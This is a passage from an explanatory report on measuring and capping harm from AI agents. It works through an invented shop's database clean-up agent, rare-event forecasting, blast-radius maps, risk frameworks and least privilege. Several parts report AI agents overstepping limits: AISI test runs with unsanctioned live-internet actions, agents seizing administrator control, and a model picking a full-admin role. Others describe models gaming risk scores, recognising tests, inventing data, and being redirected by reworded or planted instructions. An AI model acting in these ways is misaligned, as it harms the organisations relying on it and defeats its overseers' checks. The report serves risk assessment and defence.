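Their main experiments used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of models and sample sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction.

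In another experiment, closer to the work of agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown, under different standing instructions drawn from a set of 100,000. The forecasts of its highest chance of choosing the bad action were off by an average of 5 percentage points. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a model may act differently in more open situations from how it answers such questions.

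The method takes much more computation for agents. In most of the experiments, the unwanted behaviour was a specific text, whose probability a model can calculate in a single pass. The clean-up agent could delete the wrong database after any of a huge number of sequences of calls, so the shop would have to run each task many times and count the wrong deletions. Measuring a chance of 0.1% takes several thousand runs, and doing that for 1,000 tasks would take millions.

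### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs. The tester samples from an altered process in which the failure is common, then corrects for the alteration by giving each failure a weight. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of a run *x* under the original process and *q*(*x*) its probability under the altered one, then

*P*(harm) = average of [*p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)] × *h*(*x*) over the altered runs

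where *h*(*x*) is 1 if the run did harm and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the clean-up agent makes one disastrous choice in 1 of 100,000 runs, and an altered version makes it in 1 of 10. Each disaster in the altered version has a weight of 0.00001/0.1, or 0.0001. In 1,000 altered runs, the shop would see about 100 disasters, and 100 × 0.0001/1,000 equals the original rate of 1 in 100,000. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the shop would have a 99% chance of seeing no disaster.

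The estimate is reliable only if the altered version fails in all the ways that the original does. Suppose the original agent also deletes a needed database by a different route in 2 of 100,000 runs, and the altered version almost never takes that route. The 1,000 altered runs would probably miss it, and the shop would conclude that the total risk was 1 in 100,000 when it was 3 in 100,000.

Wu and Hilton (2024) introduced this approach for language models in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They altered the inputs to find text that would make a small model produce a chosen token next. These outputs had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and Wu and Hilton checked their estimates against more than four billion random samples. With about 65,000 model runs per estimate, importance sampling did better than both ordinary sampling and extrapolating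 from the model's internal values.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) have since applied the idea to the randomness in a model's output, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They keep the request fixed and make the model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing, and they could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 1.6% of 313 harmful requests in one attempt at each, but it answered 74% of them at least once in 10,000 attempts.

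Yang, Mittal and colleagues go further in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and retrain the model's weights to make the event more likely. The training also penalises large departures from the original model, so that the altered model doesn't learn just one easy way to fail. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times more efficient than ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for such events were typically within a factor of about 16.

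Yang and colleagues want to predict events like the deletion of a live database, but they tested events they could verify in text from two small models, such as whether certain tokens appear. Long agent runs are probably much harder to predict, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the original and altered models differ by 1% per token, always in the same direction, the weight after 1,000 tokens is about 21,000. A few such runs could dominate the estimate.

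Both of these methods need access to the model's weights, which the shop doesn't have if it rents a commercial model. Other work from 2026 avoids retraining or altering the model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes sampling from the original model and putting more of the sampling effort into partial outputs that seem to be leading to the event. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), bias the sampling towards outputs with unusual values of a chosen score. Yang and colleagues found that this approach produced no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, but they developed a competing method. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) deals with models whose internals are hidden from the tester, as they are for the shop.

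### Training models to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, object that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous, even in a test. They prefer to extrapolate from near misses, but show that the forecast of Jones and colleagues can be far too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the test set. They forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word on real prompts labeled toxic in WildChat. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

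A better forecasting formula may not help, because risk scores on common inputs may be poor predictors of scores on rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model itself. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set. They use the test set to forecast the highest risk scores in the deployment set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

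A model could make the forecast more accurate by becoming more dangerous on its test inputs. This happened when a model was trained to keep a password secret without any safeguard against this effect. The forecast improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. The paper's main method prevents this by ignoring any training signal that would raise a risk score.

With that protection, the squared forecast error in the password task fell by a factor of about 60, so the error itself fell by a factor of nearly 8. Training the model only to leak less reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. They also trained an agent to cross a grid with occasional traps. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a test set of 96 usually had none of these layouts, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three. In this task, the squared error fell by a factor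 of 14, but ordinary training for better performance did just as well, reducing it by a factor of 15.

The largest language model Schwarzer and Niekum trained had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The training also needs risk scores for a very large number of inputs, so it best suits developers that will need many forecasts. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password too late in its reply for the score to detect. They checked over 8,000 longer replies from each of their trained 4-billion-parameter models and found no leaks, while the untrained model leaked the password in 388.

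### A direct measurement

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a failure rate for much stronger agents in August 2026. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Shivam, 2026) reports that AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. That is 8.2% of runs, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 4.5% to 14.4%.

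AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. ETV Bharat's *UK AI Safety Body Finds OpenAI, Anthropic Agents Breached Security Rules* (2026) adds that misconfigured prompts made the task harder in some runs and pushed the agents towards breaking rules. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The shop's clean-up agent has an ordinary job and normal safeguards, so it would be wrong to apply the 8.2% to it and expect 41 such incidents a month.

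The overall rate also combines models with very different rates. Mythos 5 accounted for 9 of the 10 runs in 43 attempts, a rate of 21% with an interval of about 11% to 35%. The other six models together accounted for 1 run in 79 attempts, or 1.3%. A shop that chose its model using the combined figure would overestimate the risk from most of the models and greatly underestimate the risk from Mythos 5.

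According to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026), AISI cautioned that the events were few, the conditions were artificial, and it was unclear whether the agents believed they were in a test. Some agents also reused things that others had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent. The interval of 4.5% to 14.4% assumes independence, so the true uncertainty is larger.

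### When real use differs from the tests

Suppose the shop tests its agent in summer, and in December the accountants make database copies of a kind the agent has never seen. If such copies turn up in 1 of 2,000 tasks over the year, 6,000 real tasks would include about three. A set of 1,000 tests drawn from the whole year would have about a 61% chance of including none, and tests drawn only from the summer would always miss them.

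If the agent did harm every time it met such a copy, the rate would be 0.05% per task. That is within the 0.3% bound from 1,000 tests without harm, if the tests were drawn from the whole year. Even then, the extreme-value forecast could be much too low, because its line would describe only the familiar copies. The 3/*n* rule is cruder, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the tail.

Williams and colleagues found that changes in how people used the model mattered less than they had expected. They separated the error due to different conversations from the error due to an unrealistic simulation. With a perfect simulation, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. They recommend replaying the most recent conversations, but warn that their result may not hold when a model gains a major new ability and people start to use it differently.

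Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same source, so they don't test this problem. They suggest building test sets from past use or a small trial release. The shop could do both, for example by having a new model propose deletions for a month while the old one keeps doing the work.

### When models recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real work may behave differently in each. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 finished conversations and asked whether each was a test or real use. It classified between 98.9% and 100% of the conversations from conventional tests as tests, mostly, it seemed, because of obvious features of format such as exam-style questions. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of those simulated by replay as tests, so it could hardly tell these two kinds apart.

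A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested during the task, so the team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about it. These appeared in 26.8% of runs in a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden aim), but in 0.018% of real conversations. A monitoring model also flagged such thoughts as having affected the model's behaviour more often in alignment tests than in simulated use.

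A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias the estimated rate of harm in either direction. People usually worry that the estimate will be too low because the model behaves well only while it thinks someone is checking. But a model that thinks its targets are fake may do more harm in a test than it would in real work, which would make the estimate too high. The models in Anthropic's security exercises, for example, attacked real systems after their instructions had described a simulation.

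The developers mainly address this problem with deployment simulation, and the figures for GPT-5.2 support that approach. The shop could do the same by leaving the real names, dates and clutter in its frozen copy. A test account with ten databases named "test1" to "test10" would be easy to recognise.

### When attackers adapt

Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28% with the most dangerous of 25 rewordings. This suggests that an attacker could gain a lot just by choosing the right words. An attacker who found that wording would keep using it, so the average over all wordings would no longer be a good estimate of how often the model gives harmful answers.

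Repetition also helps an attacker. If a planted instruction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of redirecting the clean-up agent, an attacker who can get the agent to read it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only attackers who don't adapt. They propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live use and updating the forecast as new queries arrive, which would help if the attack develops gradually. Wu and Hilton hope that developers will eventually train models directly to reduce the estimated probability of a bad output. Schwarzer and Niekum found that their training still worked when the test prompts were milder than the later attacks, but the training needed examples of those attacks. For an attack nobody has seen, the shop would do better to work out what a redirected agent could damage.

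### When copies fail together

The calculation of a 78% chance of at least one harmful deletion a month assumes that errors in different tasks are independent. That assumption may not hold, because every copy of the clean-up agent uses the same model and instructions, so one misunderstanding can affect them all. An average of 1.5 harmful deletions a month could mean one or two in most months, or 18 in one month and none in the other eleven. In the second case, the chance of a harmful deletion in a given month is only 8%, but the shop could lose 18 databases before anyone understood the cause.

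Agents can also influence each other directly, as AISI's runs and the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Failure rates can also change for many users at once. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more over the life of one model than between one model and the next. They suspect that changes to the model's standing instructions explain part of this variation.

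The forecasting methods offer little help here because they don't account for a fault that appears in many tasks at once. Jones and colleagues calculate the chance of at least one failure by multiplying together the chances for separate queries, and Angell and colleagues do the same when they forecast the worst query.

Shared faults also make test results less informative. Suppose the shop gets its 1,000 clean tests by running each of 100 tasks ten times. If the agent always does the same thing on a given task, the shop has in effect run only 100 tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.3%. A 3% rate would mean 15 harmful deletions a month. Running 1,000 different tasks once each avoids this repetition.

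## From the damage permissions allow to a risk assessment

Whether the shop can accept 1.5 harmful deletions a month depends on what the agent deletes. An engineer can replace a test copy in minutes, but losing the live orders could ruin the business. The shop can work out the possible damage without predicting what the agent will do.

### Mapping the blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage with the access it holds or can obtain. An assessor can map it with five questions:

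1. Which credentials does the agent hold, including any left on the machine where it runs?
2. Which resources does each credential reach?
3. Which actions does it allow on each resource?
4. Can anyone undo each action, and how soon would they have to act?
5. What further access could the agent obtain from there?

If the last question turns up a new credential, the assessor returns to the second question. In symbols, let *R*₀ be everything the agent can reach at the start, and let *F*(*R*) be everything it could reach with credentials it finds in *R*. Each round adds the new access:

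*R*ₙ₊₁ = *R*ₙ ∪ *F*(*R*ₙ)

The map is finished when a round adds nothing. For the clean-up agent, an invented map might look like this:

| Credential | Reaches | Allows | Can anyone undo it? | Leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service account | Test copies | Reading, deleting | Yes, an engineer can make a new copy | Nothing |
| Service account | Live orders and their backups | Reading, deleting | No, the backups are in the same account | The email key, stored in a settings table |
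| Email key | Every customer's address | Sending email | No | Nothing |

The shop's database agent can send messages to customers, which nobody there intended, because someone once saved a key in a table that the agent can read.

The answer to the fourth question can depend on the route the agent takes, as it did at PocketOS. It also depends on whether the effect stays inside the organisation. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that once another organisation has received a commitment or a data transfer, the first organisation can't reverse it alone and has to rely on cooperation, contract terms or the courts, all of which work much more slowly than an agent.

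The fifth question covers other agents as well as stored keys. Reid and colleagues describe a confused deputy problem in which an agent that lacks a permission asks a second agent that has it to act, and the second agent treats the request as legitimate. If the shop also ran a refunds agent that accepted messages from the clean-up agent, refunds would belong on the map.

The map shows what the agent could do, so it stays the same whether the agent is overeager, mistaken or following an attacker's text. But it depends on an assumption about the agent's ability. In July, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of a software service by exploiting its flaws, and a list of their credentials would not have shown that access. If a model has strong hacking skills, an assessor should probably count poorly secured neighbouring systems as reachable. Tests can't safely rule these systems out, because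 an agent that fails every test might still succeed another way.

### How much access agents have

Many organisations seem to give agents more access than anyone approved. Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* reports on 1Password's May and June 2026 survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US companies. Agents reached data they weren't approved to access at about four in ten organisations. Across the survey, agents accessed roughly twice as much data as had been approved. Forty percent of the developers gave agents access that continued after the task ended.

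1Password sells credential-management software and is building a product that ties each credential to a particular agent, so it benefits from alarming results. The twofold figure is also narrower than blast radius, because it covers only the data that agents touched, and their credentials presumably allowed them to touch more. If the respondents were right, agents were granted more than twice the access that had been approved.

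They may not have been able to know. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* describes a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in which 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent takes. The article doesn't identify who ran the survey. The only outside expert it quotes is a vice-president of Illumio, a security vendor that would benefit from demand for stricter access limits.

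About a quarter of respondents in that survey had seen an agent connect to a system without approval. Similar shares had seen one access data it shouldn't have or take an unapproved action. These figures count organisations, so a company with one incident in a million tasks counts the same as a company with one a day. They show that the problem is common among companies, but they don't give the rate per task that the shop needs.

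Most respondents to the survey agreed that limiting an AI system's access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named an explicit definition of what the agent may do as one of their two main controls, fewer than chose any other option. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio thinks teams put this off because they don't yet know what a new agent should be allowed to do and don't want to disrupt its work. He advises them to begin with the agent that can reach data they must not lose. That seems sensible, although he works for a vendor, and a blast-radius map would show which agent that is.

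### Expected loss

To combine damage with likelihood, the shop needs a price for each kind of loss. Suppose losing the live orders would cost $200,000 and losing a test copy $100, both invented figures. The upper bound from 1,000 clean tests was 1.5 harmful deletions a month. At that rate, the expected loss would be $300,000 a month (1.5 × $200,000) if every deletion destroyed the live orders, or $150 a month if the agent's credential gave access only to test copies.

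The $300,000 ceiling is too high because the shop would switch the agent off after losing its orders once. A better ceiling is the 78% chance of at least one harmful deletion multiplied by $200,000, or about $155,000. Most harmful deletions would probably cost the shop less than $200,000. If 1 in 100 hit the live database and the rest hit test copies, the expected loss would be about $3,150. But the shop has no evidence for that share, because its tests produced no harmful deletions.

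Comparing the two credentials is more useful than either figure alone. Switching from one to the other divides the expected loss by 2,000. To get the same reduction by testing the agent, the shop would have to show a rate 2,000 times lower, which would take 2 million clean tests. At 80 seconds per test, one agent would need about five years.

### When an average misleads

Suppose two agents each cost the shop an average of $2,000 a month. Agent A makes small mistakes that add up to $2,000 every month. Agent B costs nothing in 99 months out of 100 and $200,000 in the other. Kaplan and Garrick object to multiplying probability by consequence because it gives cases like these the same risk, even though a single bad month with B might bankrupt the shop. B would also look like the better agent for a long time, since there is a 55% chance that five years of records would contain no loss.

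B's losses have a heavy tail, which means that rare, very large losses make up much of the total. Banks and insurers use two measures for such cases. Value at risk at 95% is the amount that losses stay within in 95% of months. Expected shortfall at 95% is the average loss in the worst 5% of months. For any level *q*,

*ES*_q = (1/(1 − *q*)) × ∫ *VaR*ᵤ d*u*, with *u* running from *q* to 1

where *VaR*ᵤ is the value at risk at level *u*.

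| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average month | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Value at risk, 95% | $2,000 | $0 |
| Expected shortfall, 95% | $2,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | $2,000 | $200,000 |

Value at risk makes B look harmless because its bad month is rarer than 1 in 20. Expected shortfall at the 95% level averages that month with four harmless ones. The shop should calculate expected shortfall from monthly totals instead of single deletions, because harmful deletions can cluster.

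Expected shortfall is hard to estimate because it depends on the largest losses, for which there is least data. Many heavy-tailed losses roughly follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss greater than *x* is (*m*/*x*)^α for some minimum loss *m*. If α is greater than 1, expected shortfall is α/(α − 1) times value at risk. That is 1.5 times if α is 3, 3 times if α is 1.5 and 11 times if α is 1.1. If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, so the average of the recorded losses never settles on a value, however long the record grows.

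Nobody can estimate α for agents with much confidence. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases record harms only once they become public, which favours dramatic cases, and that companies have reputational reasons not to disclose smaller failures. A curve fitted to these records would therefore describe the distribution of reported harms rather than of all harms.

The blast-radius map can limit the tail of the curve. If no deletion the agent can make costs more than $100, the shape of the curve above $100 doesn't matter, although many deletions could still add up. The limit is only as accurate as the map's cost estimates. The shop can reasonably estimate the cost of deleting a test copy, but it would struggle to estimate the cost of an email to every customer, because that depends on the email's content.

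### What published methods ask for

Several published methods try to make this kind of analysis routine. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) presents the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency and a Singapore university. Khoo, Foo and Lee propose a shared risk register in place of detailed, custom assessments of every agent, which they consider unsustainable in the long run.

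Each entry in the register needs a source, a failure mode and a hazard. The source may be a component (the model, its instructions, tools or memory), the design of the system, or a capability. A capability is something the agent can do on its own, such as running code or making payments. The failure mode is a fault in the agent, manipulation from outside, or a malfunctioning tool. The hazard is the resulting harm, such as corrupted data. For the shop, one entry could read "The agent deletes a database in use because it misreads the date of last use." Here the source is the capability to manage data, the failure mode is a fault in the agent, and the hazard is lost data.

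The framework concentrates on capabilities because lists of tools go out of date. Different tools can also do the same job, and a single tool can have several uses. A connection to the code-hosting service GitHub, for example, lets an agent both read proposed changes and submit its own code. Khoo and colleagues also argue that systems with more capabilities are riskier. Counting capabilities is a reasonable way to sort a large number of agents, but it can't replace a blast-radius map, because the clean-up agent has few capabilities and can still destroy the business with one of them.

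They suggest keeping a risk in the register only if academic research or industry cases support it. This keeps the register short, but it conflicts with the category that Kaplan and Garrick added for scenarios nobody has thought of. For example, a register built this way would have had no entry for agents using a software service as a message board before they first did so.

Eticas, a commercial auditor, scores risks by the worst result. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) gives the example of an early version of GPT-4, which got the worst grade, E, after disclosing personal data in 0%, 51% and 84% of trials as the prompts pushed it harder. The average, 45%, would hide both the 0% and the 84%. Eticas converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5, takes the highest, and adds a label showing whether the bad results were isolated or widespread.

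Grading by the peak suits an auditor who has to find weaknesses, but it makes the grade depend partly on how thoroughly the auditor tests, because another test can raise the peak but never lower it. It also ignores how often users would encounter the bad conditions. Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe the severity boundaries in this example as a first calibration, and Eticas keeps most of its other boundaries private.

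*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) offers a template that an organisation completes before it deploys an agent and again whenever the agent's authority changes. The questions include who delegated each permission, how much the agent may spend, who can stop it, and which call reverses each action. The organisation must give evidence for each answer. The template also has a row for expected harm, calculated from four factors.

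| Method | What it asks | What it scores | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khoo and colleagues | Source, failure mode and hazard of each risk | Controls, in three levels of importance | Which risks belong on the register |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | How a named risk shows up in tests | Severity from 0 to 5, then a grade from A to E | Which systems and conditions to test |
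| Darapaneni and colleagues | Authority, limits, reversibility and liability, with evidence | Expected harm, as a product of four factors | The value of every factor |
| Reid and colleagues | Who governs the agents that interact, and who can act on each risk | Nothing | Which controls are worth their cost |

Governments have also issued guidance for agents. In 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. Reid and colleagues recommend both for organisations that run single agents. Citing the Singapore framework, they advise enrolling each agent in the organisation's own identity system rather than running it on a temporary service account or a borrowed user credential. The clean-up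 agent uses a shared account, so it would not meet this standard.

In the United States, the main general reference is the risk management framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Khoo and colleagues find that this framework and the EU AI Act both offer clear principles, but that neither examines specific technical measures. An assessor could follow both and still not know whether the clean-up agent's credential is too broad.

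### Multiplying the factors

Darapaneni and colleagues write expected harm as

Expected harm = *P*(failure) × exposure × action authority × propagation

Exposure is how much the organisation could lose in the affected system, and action authority is how much the agent can change without a person's approval. Propagation is the number of steps that follow a failure before someone catches it. The paper presents the formula as conceptual and doesn't claim to have calibrated it. The formula is meant to show that an organisation can reduce harm by narrowing authority or catching failures sooner, even if the model doesn't improve.

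That conclusion is sound, as the shop's two credentials illustrate, but the multiplication is harder to defend. Multiplying the probability of a failure by other factors gives an expected loss only if those factors multiply to the average loss when a failure occurs, and these three don't. If the agent deletes the live orders and five further steps follow, the formula gives five times $200,000, although the orders are worth $200,000. If nothing follows, propagation is zero and so is the expected harm. The PocketOS deletion took a single call, so the formula, read literally, would assign it no harm.

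Propagation does matter. Reid and colleagues recount a 2025 experiment in which several agents were organising an event together. One of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another agent created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, even though people kept telling them it wasn't real. The original error was trivial and nearly all the harm came from its spread, whereas in the PocketOS case nearly all the harm came from the first step, so a single multiplier can't describe both.

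Even with well-defined factors, multiplying their averages underestimates the expected loss when the factors rise together. Suppose 90% of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure and $100 at stake, and 10% are hard, with a 2% chance of failure and $200,000 at stake. The average chance of failure is 0.29% and the average stake is $20,090, so their product is about $58 per task. The true expected loss is about $400 per task, nearly seven times as much, because the agent is more likely to fail when more is at stake. This pattern seems likely for agents, since complicated systems tend to be both valuable and easy to misread.

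Many organisations use ratings from 1 to 5 instead of probabilities and dollars, which makes the problem worse. The ratings show only order, but multiplying them treats them as amounts. If a test copy rates 1 for impact and the live database rates 5, multiplying each by the same likelihood makes the live database look five times as risky, when at the shop's prices it is 2,000 times as risky.

The shop would do better to list separate scenarios, as Kaplan and Garrick do, multiply each scenario's probability by its damage, and add up the results. If damage spreads in a scenario, the spread counts as part of that scenario's damage. The four factors are still a good checklist for finding ways to lower the total.

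### What a check is worth

An expected loss can also help the shop decide how many actions a person should review. Darapaneni and colleagues give the average cost per action as

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *ha*(1 + *βa*)

where *a* is the share of actions the agent takes without review, *c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* makes that harm grow as more actions go unreviewed. If *h* is greater than *c*, the cheapest choice is to review everything. Otherwise, the lowest cost is at *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), or at 1 if this is larger than 1.

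A 15-second review by an engineer who costs $60 an hour costs $0.25. The agent makes 2,000 changes a month, so an expected monthly loss of $300,000 is $150 per change, and the shop should review every change. With the credential that reaches only test copies, the expected loss is $0.075 per change, and the shop should review nothing if *β* is 1 and about 42% of changes if *β* is 2. Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that no one has estimated these values and call for measurements of harm per unreviewed action in real use.

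The formula also assumes that a review stops all harm. The testers in Anthropic's study stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, reviewing a change with $150 in expected harm would save about $20 for every $0.25 spent, which is still an excellent return. But the shop would expect to lose about $259,000 a month even if it followed the formula exactly.

Darapaneni and colleagues set the total budget using a result from the economics of information security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under certain assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach, the best investment never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. For an expected loss of $300,000 a month, the limit is about $110,000. If we replace the upper bound with the shop's best guess of a 0.05% chance of a harmful deletion per task, the limit falls to about $18,000. The rule is based on the average loss,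 so a company that could not survive its worst month might reasonably spend more.

### When nobody can list the activities

All these calculations start from a list of things that could go wrong. Conventional risk management requires an assessor to approve the full written scope of each new activity before it starts. Reid and colleagues observe that this doesn't work for agents with a broad remit, because nobody can list all their possible activities. Many such agents never get past the experimental stage because assessors refuse to approve behaviour they can't describe.

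The usual solution is to restrict the agent until all its activities can be listed. This would work for the clean-up agent, which has one job, but not for a general assistant that handles whatever its principal sends, because the restrictions would remove the reason for having it.

A blast-radius map avoids part of this problem, since an account contains a finite number of databases and permissions even if the agent can use them in endless ways. It works well for deletion, where the damage depends mainly on the target, but badly for actions whose effect depends on their content. For example, the single entry "Can send email to any customer" covers everything from a delivery notice to a promise of free goods.

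Reid and colleagues raise two ways forward without recommending either. One is to assess the agent's plans instead of the agent. A plan to delete four named databases is specific enough for an ordinary assessment, even if the agent that wrote it could have done many other things. However, the shop would have to assess 500 plans a month and still make sure the agent kept to them.

The other approach is to treat the agent more like an apprentice or a new employee on probation, gathering evidence of its fitness over time and granting it more permissions as its record grows. The 3/*n* rule shows how slowly those permissions could grow. Suppose the shop will accept an expected loss of at most $1,000 a month, calculated from the upper bound. After *n* harmless tasks, the bound is 1,500/*n* harmful events a month, so each event can cost at most 2*n*/3 dollars.

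| Harmless tasks | Time at 500 a month | Largest loss per event the shop could risk |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 month | $333 |
| 3,000 | 6 months | $2,000 |
| 6,000 | 1 year | $4,000 |
| 300,000 | 50 years | $200,000 |

The agent could reasonably earn permission to delete test copies in its first month of probation but, at least by this rule, could never earn permission to delete the live orders. Unlike an employee, who is still the same person after passing probation, the agent changes when the provider replaces its model. Its record would then have to start again, or nearly so, and providers replace models far more often than every 50 years.

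### Who answers for the agent

Reid and colleagues object to their own comparison with an employee. An AI system "is not sanctionable and cannot be held answerable for its actions", so its good record doesn't give the same assurance as an employee's would. Dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, whereas an employee on probation knows they could be dismissed for carelessness, and that knowledge continues to influence them after probation ends.

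The objection seems stronger against using the record as a substitute for accountability than against collecting it. Engineers certify brakes from test results, but someone at the manufacturer still has to answer for a crash. An organisation with an agent also needs someone who is accountable for it. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to be responsible for every agent, including its actions and the limits on them.

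Companies don't agree on who should be responsible. In the 1Password survey, 65% of respondents thought responsibility should move to a different person, and 5% said the agent itself was accountable. Jason Meller of 1Password would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible, regardless of who wrote the prompts. Nandakumara would give responsibility to the business leader who approved the use, with the head of security responsible for the limits.

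Under Meller's rule, responsibility at the shop falls on the engineer who created the service account, and under Nandakumara's it falls on the manager who wanted the databases cleaned up. Darapaneni and colleagues cite a principle from the economics of accident law that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply. For the live orders, that is the engineer, who can narrow the credential. If the manager insisted on a broad credential to save time, liability would fall on the manager instead. The shop should decide this when it grants the access, because after an accident everyone has a reason to blame someone else.

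### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act turns part of this into law. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces. Oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting it is used in. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

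The requirement doesn't apply yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but according to Darapaneni and colleagues, its duties take effect in stages up to 2028, following amendments known as the Omnibus. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act names, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

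An agent that removes old database copies would probably not count as high-risk, however much damage it could do to the shop, because the Act classifies systems mainly by their effect on people's health, safety and rights. If the shop used the same agent to sort job applications, Article 14 would apply from December 2027.

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action, and it sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. A provider could supply a clear approval screen and a working stop button, and the people using them might still miss most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether that counts as effective oversight. A stop button would also be of little use against a deletion that takes nine seconds unless someone was already watching.

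## Limiting what the agent is able to do

If the database service blocks an agent from deleting live orders, nobody has to stop the agent in time. Ordinary code outside the model enforces the block, so it works regardless of why the agent tried to delete them. Writing "never touch the live database" in the agent's instructions gives much weaker protection, because the model processes that instruction along with everything else in its context and may still attempt the deletion.

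### A ceiling on losses

Suppose an agent can take at most *N* actions, no single action can cost more than *c*, and a separate cap stops the agent before its actions could cost more than *C* in total. Its loss *L* then has a ceiling:

*L* ≤ min(*N* × *c*, *C*)

The shop can calculate the most it could lose on a task without knowing how likely the agent is to fail. If the clean-up agent's credential reaches only test copies, where a mistaken deletion costs $100, and allows four deletions per task, no task can cost more than $400. But 500 tasks a month could still cost $200,000, as much as losing the live orders. For that to happen, the agent would have to delete 2,000 copies that people needed, which is very unlikely if its mistakes are independent but more plausible if one misreading affects every task. The shop therefore also needs a monthly cap.

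The cap is hard to set because it counts every deletion, right or wrong. A cap of $20,000 a month allows 200 deletions, which the agent would use up in 50 tasks, or about three days. The shop could use the cap as a checkpoint instead, so that after every 200 deletions the agent stops until an engineer has asked whether anyone is missing a copy. That means about ten checks a month. If each check found every wrong deletion, the shop could lose at most $20,000 before someone noticed. The maximum loss is actually somewhat higher, because the finance team might not notice for several checks that a copy it opens once a quarter is gone. It would be higher still if the blast-radius map had left out a stored key.

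### Least privilege

Least privilege lowers *c* by removing access that the task never uses. The clean-up agent doesn't need access to the live orders, so the shop can remove that access without reducing the number of tasks the agent completes.

Many systems offer permissions in ready-made bundles, called roles, which can make an agent's access harder to limit. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and an automated check stopped it. A person in a hurry could easily make the same choice, since using one broad role avoids having to work out which narrow ones the job needs.

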